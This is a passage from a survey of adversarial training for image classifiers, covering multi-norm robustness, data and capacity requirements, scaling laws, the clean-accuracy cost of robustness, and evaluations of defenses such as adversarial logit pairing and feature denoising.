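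An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ but can't shift thousands of other features by much. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the average of every other feature, but not x₀. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀ in an input with y = +1, while the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the other features in an input with y = −1. Both perturbed inputs usually have x₀ = −1 and other features that average +η. They follow the same distribution but have different labels, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier's error rate is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

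Real images need not behave like this, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained a single network on CIFAR-10 by running every attack on each training image and using the most harmful result. The budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. Separate networks trained for each norm reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against their own attack. If the two goals did not conflict, the single network could have reached 66.2% against an attacker who chooses the worse attack for each image, but it reached 61.1%. In the same test, the network trained only on ℓ∞ examples reached 16.4% and the one trained only on ℓ1 examples reached 53.1%, so robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

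MNIST was harder, and training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy against the worst of the three, although networks trained on each type separately did well against it. The network trained on all three had learned threshold filters to resist ℓ∞ attacks. These filters masked the gradients that the other attacks relied on, so its weakness to them did not show up during training. Multi-step training can therefore also lower its loss by masking gradients, which researchers had mainly associated with one-step training.

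A network that resists each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation, splitting the budget between them. Against networks trained on both kinds of attack, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations changes the score by a weighted average of the changes from the two full perturbations, so the mixture can't be more damaging than the stronger of the two.

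The cost of this training grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and a defender can't list every change an attacker might make.

### Are small perturbations the right problem?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the whole approach in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that papers on defenses had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They saw no clear reason to treat a small change to a correctly classified image as a different kind of security problem from an ordinary error or an input the attacker creates from scratch. Goodfellow, who had introduced the ℓ∞ limit four years earlier, was a co-author.

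The 2017 CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who can submit any similar photograph would need about eight attempts on average to cause an error. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has no reason to keep the change invisible, and can crop the picture, add a border or choose another one.

One reply is that the norm ball is a minimal test. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a network that fails inside the ball isn't secure against less restricted attackers either. Li and colleagues similarly call robustness under several norms "a minimum requirement" for resisting attacks with no limit on distance.

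This reply justifies testing within the norm ball better than it justifies training only for the ball. The MNIST networks that did best under ℓ∞ attacks did worse than ordinary networks when an attacker shifted the digit or changed 12 pixels. A defender who expects shifts or changes to a few pixels could therefore lose security by training against ℓ∞ attacks.

Most benchmarks still use a few fixed balls. Scionis and colleagues object to ranking defenses at a single ε and write that the available benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels. They propose testing under four norms, but their method still measures distance from an original image, so it doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection.

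### Language models

Text has no natural ε, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. But a language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and min-max training can perturb these embeddings or the model's internal activations within a norm ball. Gradient steps and projections then work as they do for images, but the ball is a poorer match for what a real attacker can do. A user can enter only text, so most points in the ball correspond to no possible input, while a reworded request may lie far outside it. The budget also has no fixed unit like a brightness level, so a network can make a perturbation of fixed size insignificant by enlarging its internal values, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with hidden layers in 2014.

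## How much model capacity and data does robust training need?

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, even under a single norm and a fixed perturbation budget. The network may have been too small to represent a robust classifier, or 50,000 training images may have been too few to learn one. Researchers tested network size first, but later experiments suggest that the amount of data limited robustness on CIFAR-10 more than network size did.

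### Why separating balls is harder than separating points

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes than an ordinary classifier does. If class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1), a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point becomes a square with sides of 1.6. The squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but it can't be a straight line. Any line with both A squares on one side also has the whole strip between them on that side. This strip reaches up to height 0.8 and the B square comes down to 0.2, so part of the B square would be on the A side. A classifier that labels everything between the vertical lines at 1 and 3 as class B, and everything else as class A, is robust.

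In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proved that the difference in complexity can be much larger. In one artificial task, the label and every pixel are either +1 or −1, and each pixel matches the label 51% of the time. The sum of 100,000 pixels averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, more than enough to reverse its sign. Every linear classifier has this weakness to some degree, but rounding each pixel to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the perturbation.

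In Nakkiran's second task, one pixel reveals the label by a difference small enough for the attacker to erase. The remaining pixels determine the label too, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. A classifier can read the label from that pixel if there is no attacker, but it has to compute the function to be robust. These tasks prove that robustness can require a far more complex classifier, but they don't show that it does for photographs.

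### Larger networks in 2016 and 2017

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks of layers to Inception v3 and repeated their one-step adversarial training. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 73.5% to 75.4% at ε = 2/255, and from 73.9% to 74.4% at 16/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in the deeper model, compared with 0.8 in the original.

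They also varied the number of filters in every layer from half to twice the usual number, and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. For adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose steadily with size under one-step attacks and came close to 1 at double width. Under multi-step attacks it also mostly rose, but stayed well below 1. The one-step results are weak evidence for the value of capacity because these networks had masked gradients, and a larger network might be better at making the attack fail without being more robust.

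The 2017 experiments avoided most of this problem by using PGD. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in its fully connected layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. Even the small networks learned to recognize digits with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

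Making the same prediction for every image can minimize the worst-case loss. A network that always assigns each of ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.3 under any attack. If a small network can't represent a robust classifier, an attacker can push its loss above 2.3 whenever its predictions depend on the image. Larger networks did learn to distinguish digits under attack, and their worst-case loss kept falling as their size grew.

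For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared their standard network with the wide one:

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 92.7% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Making two adjacent layers ten times as wide gives 100 times as many weights between them. Widening the PGD-trained network in this way added 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, which Kurakin and colleagues used as their measure, fell slightly from 55% to 52%. Mądry and colleagues still expected larger networks to improve the results.

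### Robust on the training images only

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offered a different explanation. A wide network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under PGD attack, but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalize. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images.

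The wide network was therefore large enough to be robust on its training images, which may explain why the extra width helped so little on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

They checked this by training on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, their largest dataset, with over 600,000 training images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, too, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than the same clean accuracy.

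### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust learning can require more data whatever the algorithm. In their first model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σz

The positive class is centred at θ, a vector of length √d, and the negative class at −θ. Each entry of z is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ scales the noise. The learner gets labelled examples but not θ.

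Suppose σ is at most a small constant times the fourth root of d. The paper's main results are then:

- **Ordinary accuracy:** One labelled example is enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%.
- **Robust accuracy:** Under an ℓ∞ attack of moderate size ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for an error of at most 1%. When the noise is at the top of the allowed range, no algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples.

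The classifier in the first result multiplies its one training example by that example's label to get a weight vector w = yx, and labels a new input by the sign of w·x.

The classifier isn't robust, for example, when d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is 1, and σ = 4. On a new input, the score w·x averages 3,072 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 940, so the error is below 0.1%. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise and average about 3.3 in absolute value, so the score falls by about 5,050 and the classifier is nearly always wrong.

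Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 4 to 1. The weights then average about 1.17 in absolute value, and the attacker can lower the score by only about 1,790. That leaves an average score of 1,280, with typical noise of about 320, so the error rate under attack is below 0.1%. Errors in the weights do little harm to ordinary accuracy because they mostly cancel out on a new input, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

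The theorems describe how the data requirement grows with the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but robust training doesn't necessarily need 55 times as many photographs, because the theorems don't specify the constants and photographs don't come from two Gaussian distributions. The lower bound also divides by log d, and √d / log d is only about 7 for an image of this size.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra data

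In the proof of the lower bound, θ is drawn at random and a learner sees n examples. The learner's best estimate of θ is a vector m, close to the average of the examples after each is multiplied by its label. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs are centred on m and new negative inputs on −m, and both have the same spread.

If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The attack depends only on the training examples, so the same perturbation works against every classifier trained on them.

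The remaining step is to find the number of examples, n, at which the largest entry of m exceeds the attacker's budget, ε. The entries of m have a typical size of √(n / (σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is roughly √(2 log d) times that size. When σ² is about √d, the largest entry stays below ε until n reaches about ε²√d / (2 log d).

### Binary pixels need less data

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every pixel is +1 or −1, and each class has its own pattern. A pixel matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy.

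But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to +1 or −1 needs only one training example to be robust against any ε below 1, because rounding undoes the attack. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the kind of data and the classifier, even when ordinary learning is equally easy.

MNIST is close to this second model because its images are almost black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed brightness thresholds, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

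### Could computation be the obstacle?

A month later, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. A robust classifier might not exist, finding one might take too much data, finding one might take too much computation, or nobody had yet found the right algorithm. People recognize slightly altered images without difficulty, which is evidence that a robust classifier can exist. The paper argues against the data explanation and shows that the computational one is possible.

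Suppose a learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner can measure every candidate's worst-case error on the training examples and keep the best. A bad candidate is unlikely to look good on many examples, so the number of examples needed grows only with log N. In Schmidt and colleagues' d-dimensional Gaussian model, there are essentially 2^d candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. That is a manageable amount of data, but the learner would have to check about 2^3,072 candidates for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

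Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task on which a linear classifier quickly learns to be accurate. A modest number of examples contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, but learning one takes exponentially long. Their proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent is one of these, since it follows the average gradient over many examples.

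In November 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues proved a stronger version of this result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption instead of restricting algorithms to statistical queries, and the task has a classifier that tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

The two groups' theorems are compatible. Robust learning can need about √d times as much data as standard learning, and it can also be too slow even with enough data. But both groups studied artificial tasks, so only experiments could show which problem mattered for images.

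### Adding images without labels

If too little data was the obstacle, more images should help. Four groups reported in 2019 that the extra images didn't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting the robust error into two parts. One part is the error on clean images, which takes labels to measure. The other is how often a perturbation changes the prediction, which can be measured without labels.

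In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that, in the Gaussian model, the extra data that robustness requires can be entirely unlabelled. They train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and average these as if the guesses were correct. If five out of six guesses are right, the wrong ones cancel part of the signal, and the average tends towards (5/6 − 1/6)θ = ⅔θ. This points in the same direction as θ, and with enough examples the noise averages out.

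For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images and guessed their labels with a network trained in the standard way. They then trained a new network on these images and the CIFAR-10 training set with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The table compares the new network's accuracy at ε = 8/255 with that of earlier methods.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack tried |
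|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2017 network | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with the same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that more data doesn't help without adversarial training. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points of robust accuracy. Restoring the labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images did.

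However, adding training data can widen the gap in error on unperturbed test data between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers before the gap eventually starts to narrow. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for Gaussian and binary models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found another sign that adversarial training has too little data. Ordinary networks usually improve or hold steady on test images however long they train. In PGD training, robust accuracy peaks and then falls on test images while it continues to rise on training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It is slower than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training and affects multi-step training too.

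| Dataset and ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaks shortly after the first learning rate reduction, at epoch 100. Stopping there gained 8.2 points, about four times the gain from the tenfold increase in width in 2017. Robust overfitting may also have hidden some of the benefit of that extra width, if both 2017 networks were trained well past their peaks.

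Stopping early also removed most of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy against about 46% for PGD training, but it had used a network saved near its peak. With the same network design, the same attack and early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7%. Choosing when to stop by looking at test results is a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing the stopping point with 1,000 images held out from the training set. On a smaller network, the result was only 0.2 points worse.

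They tried several other remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, hiding part of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none was better than stopping early. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 unlabelled images clearly improved on it, raising the smaller network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%. Wider networks also reached higher peak robust accuracy, but their accuracy declined afterwards too.

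### Generated images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used artificial images instead of collecting real ones. The images came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Earlier groups had added such images to adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues kept almost the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

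| Generated images | Smaller network (28 layers) | Larger network (70 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| 50 million | 67.17% | 70.69% |

The networks in the second row also trained for at least four times as long, so the number of images doesn't explain the whole gain. The larger network's advantage grew from 2.2 to 3.5 points with more images, which suggests that capacity helps more when there is enough data. An earlier network with the larger design reached 57.14% when trained without generated images. Wang and colleagues also report that their generated images eliminated robust overfitting.

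Training on more images clearly helped, which supports the idea that robust training needs more data, but the diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10 alone. The original 50,000 images must therefore have contained enough information for at least 70.69% robust accuracy, and PGD training had failed to extract it. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that generates its own images, so a limit of that kind can't explain why the 2017 network reached only 45.8%. At least part of the problem was the training method, which is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' third and fourth explanations.

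### Scaling laws

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how capacity and data work together. Its researchers adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas to the results. The basic form is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. They let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, since poor images help less and raise E.

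With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, each should be about ten times as large. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, about one point higher.

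The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The study's best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy with a little over 10^21 operations. These forecasts are very uncertain because they extend so far beyond the data, but the gains from each increase in computation were already small.

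Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that this network got wrong, to find out what a perfect score would require. They got about 64% right. If they had also been right on every other image, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable or the image now seemed to show something else. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

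The close match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The human figure comes from only three people and depends on which images fooled one network. A stronger network would fail on a different set of images, and people might do better or worse on those. No stronger network on RobustBench has yet tested the forecast.

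## What does robust training cost in ordinary accuracy and computation?

Networks trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. They also take several times as much computation to train, which is one reason multi-step training was not applied to ImageNet until 2018.

### Why the effect on clean accuracy reversed

In 2014, adversarial training reduced errors on clean MNIST digits. In 2016, it lowered the clean accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet model by 0.8 percentage points. In 2017, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%.

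The amount of training data explains part of this reversal. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. It acted as data augmentation by teaching the network that small changes to the pixels don't change the digit. The benefit shrank with more images, and with all the data, adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy.

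The perturbation budget matters too. The table shows their results for ℓ∞ PGD training on the full datasets.

| Dataset and ε | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
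| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At the smallest MNIST budget, PGD training cost nothing. On CIFAR-10 it cost 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255.

Training on weak attacks lowers clean accuracy less than training on strong ones, but it also gives less robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks with mostly small perturbations, which lowered clean accuracy only a little but gave almost no resistance to multi-step attacks. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues trained a 152-layer ImageNet network only on much stronger attacks, with 30 steps and ε = 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

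Mixing clean images into the training data recovers some of the lost accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with half of each batch clean, accuracy on clean images rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the two goals can conflict even with unlimited data. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

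- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of ηy, where η is small.

Tramèr and Boneh later used a very similar task to study several kinds of perturbation at once.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is about 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier has to rely on the weak features to achieve high clean accuracy.

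An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. Reversing the strong feature would take a change of 2, far more than the attacker can make.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ, where δ is the largest clean error allowed

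For p = 0.95, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with a clean error of 1% therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a clean error of 4% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit, with a clean error of 5% and a robust accuracy of 95%.

This happens because the attacker can make ordinary inputs look like the rare ones whose strong feature is wrong. These make up 5% of clean inputs, and their weak features still follow the true label's distribution. A classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most one fifth of them wrong, so it must usually predict the label that the weak features indicate.

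The attacker then gives the weak features of every input the distribution of the opposite label. In 95% of inputs, the strong feature is now right and the weak features disagree with it. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the rare clean inputs whose features disagree, so it follows the strong feature on at most one fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label.

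Enough data produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, but not in this task, where no such classifier exists. Adversarial training still works as intended here. For a linear classifier, it removes all the weight from the weak features, which leaves both clean and robust accuracy at p.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that distinguishes MNIST 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They then ran ordinary training on only the most informative pixels. As they gradually added less informative ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

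One objection is that people recognize images accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so a good robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use faint patterns that people ignore. A network that had to ignore them too would lose accuracy.

### Are real images separated enough to avoid the conflict?

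Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in real images. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier is always correct, with or without the attack.

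One study measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, merges some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

| Dataset | Typical ε | 2ε | Closest training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
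| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset they are larger than 2ε, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images. On CIFAR-10, any two images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel, while changing both images by the allowed 8/255 could close a gap of only 16 levels. The MNIST distances would still exceed 2ε at the more common ε of 0.3, where 2ε is 0.6.

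Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task do overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise in the weak features is unbounded. However, a sample from that task would pass the same distance test. With 60,000 examples and 3,072 weak features, every pair of examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, well above 2ε, which would be about 0.2. Points with thousands of features are nearly always far apart under ℓ∞, so a large gap between the images in a dataset is weak evidence that the classes themselves don't overlap.

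The nearest-image classifier also needs to know every image that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing datasets and don't prove that a classifier could be perfect on all future images. They also leave open how to train such a classifier.

Their experiments give better evidence that current training methods cause much of the loss. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, though it may have partly memorized them. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared on new images, where an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of clean test images.

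If poor generalization causes the loss of accuracy, techniques that improve generalization should reduce it. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES training on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout closed almost half of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training.

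Carmon and colleagues trained a network with 500,000 extra images, and it beat the 2017 network on both clean and robust accuracy. This is further evidence that the trade-off between the two isn't fixed. Some of the loss in clean accuracy is therefore avoidable, but these experiments can't show whether all of it is.

### The accuracy cost in 2026

*VanillaBench* compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with published results for ordinary networks. The table includes only the robust networks that *VanillaBench* matched to a result for an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

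| Dataset and limit | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 20.5 |

The average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is 7.9 points, the same as the 2017 network's, although many of the later networks are far more robust. The most robust network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, above the 2017 network's 87.3% but below the best ordinary network's 99.5%. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, where the network has to distinguish 100 classes instead of ten.

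The true loss of clean accuracy may be larger than these figures show. About a quarter of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra data, which also improves clean accuracy. For the ImageNet comparison, *VanillaBench* used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better versions were available. The ordinary results also come from different sources, so training conditions varied.

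The loss of accuracy has persisted after years of work, as one would expect if accurate classifiers need fragile features, but it could also mean that nobody has found a good enough training method.

### Counting gradient computations

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch of images, by running the images forward through the network and then working backward from the loss. One-step adversarial training needs another to find the perturbation, including when it uses a random start. PGD training with K steps needs K more, for a total of K + 1:

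| Training | Gradients for the attack | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 |
| One-step | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps (CIFAR-10 in 2017) | 7 | 8 |
| PGD, 30 steps (Xie and colleagues on ImageNet) | 30 | 31 |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST in 2017) | 40 | 41 |

Actual training times come close to this count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training of the wide CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes, or almost four days, for seven-step PGD training, which is 6.9 times as long. The extra time is manageable for a small MNIST network but much harder to accommodate for ImageNet, which has over a million much larger images.

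### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to try the 2017 method on ImageNet. Training took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor (GPU) each, including three backups. Like Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, they trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. In each attack, they tried to make the model predict a particular wrong label.

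PGD training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with ε up to 16/255. This was little better than the 1.5% that the 2016 network had managed. Kannan and colleagues then added a penalty on the difference between the network's logits, its scores for each label, for the clean and adversarial versions of an image:

loss = adversarial training loss + λ × average of ‖z(x) − z(x_adv)‖²

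Here z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label both a cat and its altered copy as cats. The penalty also trains it to give the two images similar logits, which should encourage it to ignore the perturbation. Accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, and clean accuracy was 72%.

However, their attacks took at most ten steps. One of their results also suggests that the tests were too weak. On MNIST, a network trained on noisy images with a penalty on large logits, and without adversarial examples, had 86.4% accuracy under PGD. Penalties on logits may have made the attack less effective without making the network much more robust.

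Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps at ε = 16/255, a targeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

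The penalty made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the method departs from the min-max objective by including a loss on clean images and by training on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label instead of maximizing the loss on the true one.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the 27.9% came from different networks, which they had not released. The new attack therefore doesn't directly disprove that figure but leaves little reason to trust it, because the original test stopped after ten steps.

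Kannan and colleagues made adversarial examples on their own network that lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network to 47.1%, from 66.6% under earlier black-box attacks. This finding doesn't depend on Kannan and colleagues' defense.

### Feature denoising

Xie and colleagues used far more computation. Training their 152-layer network on 30-step targeted attacks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 6,700 GPU-hours. Each update used only adversarial images.

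They also changed the network's design, because they had noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the image produces strong, noisy signals inside the network, in areas with no relevant content. They added denoising blocks, which replace the value at each position with a weighted average of the values at all positions, then combine the result with the original values. The table gives accuracy under targeted PGD at ε = 16/255.

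| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 layers | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| 152 layers with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

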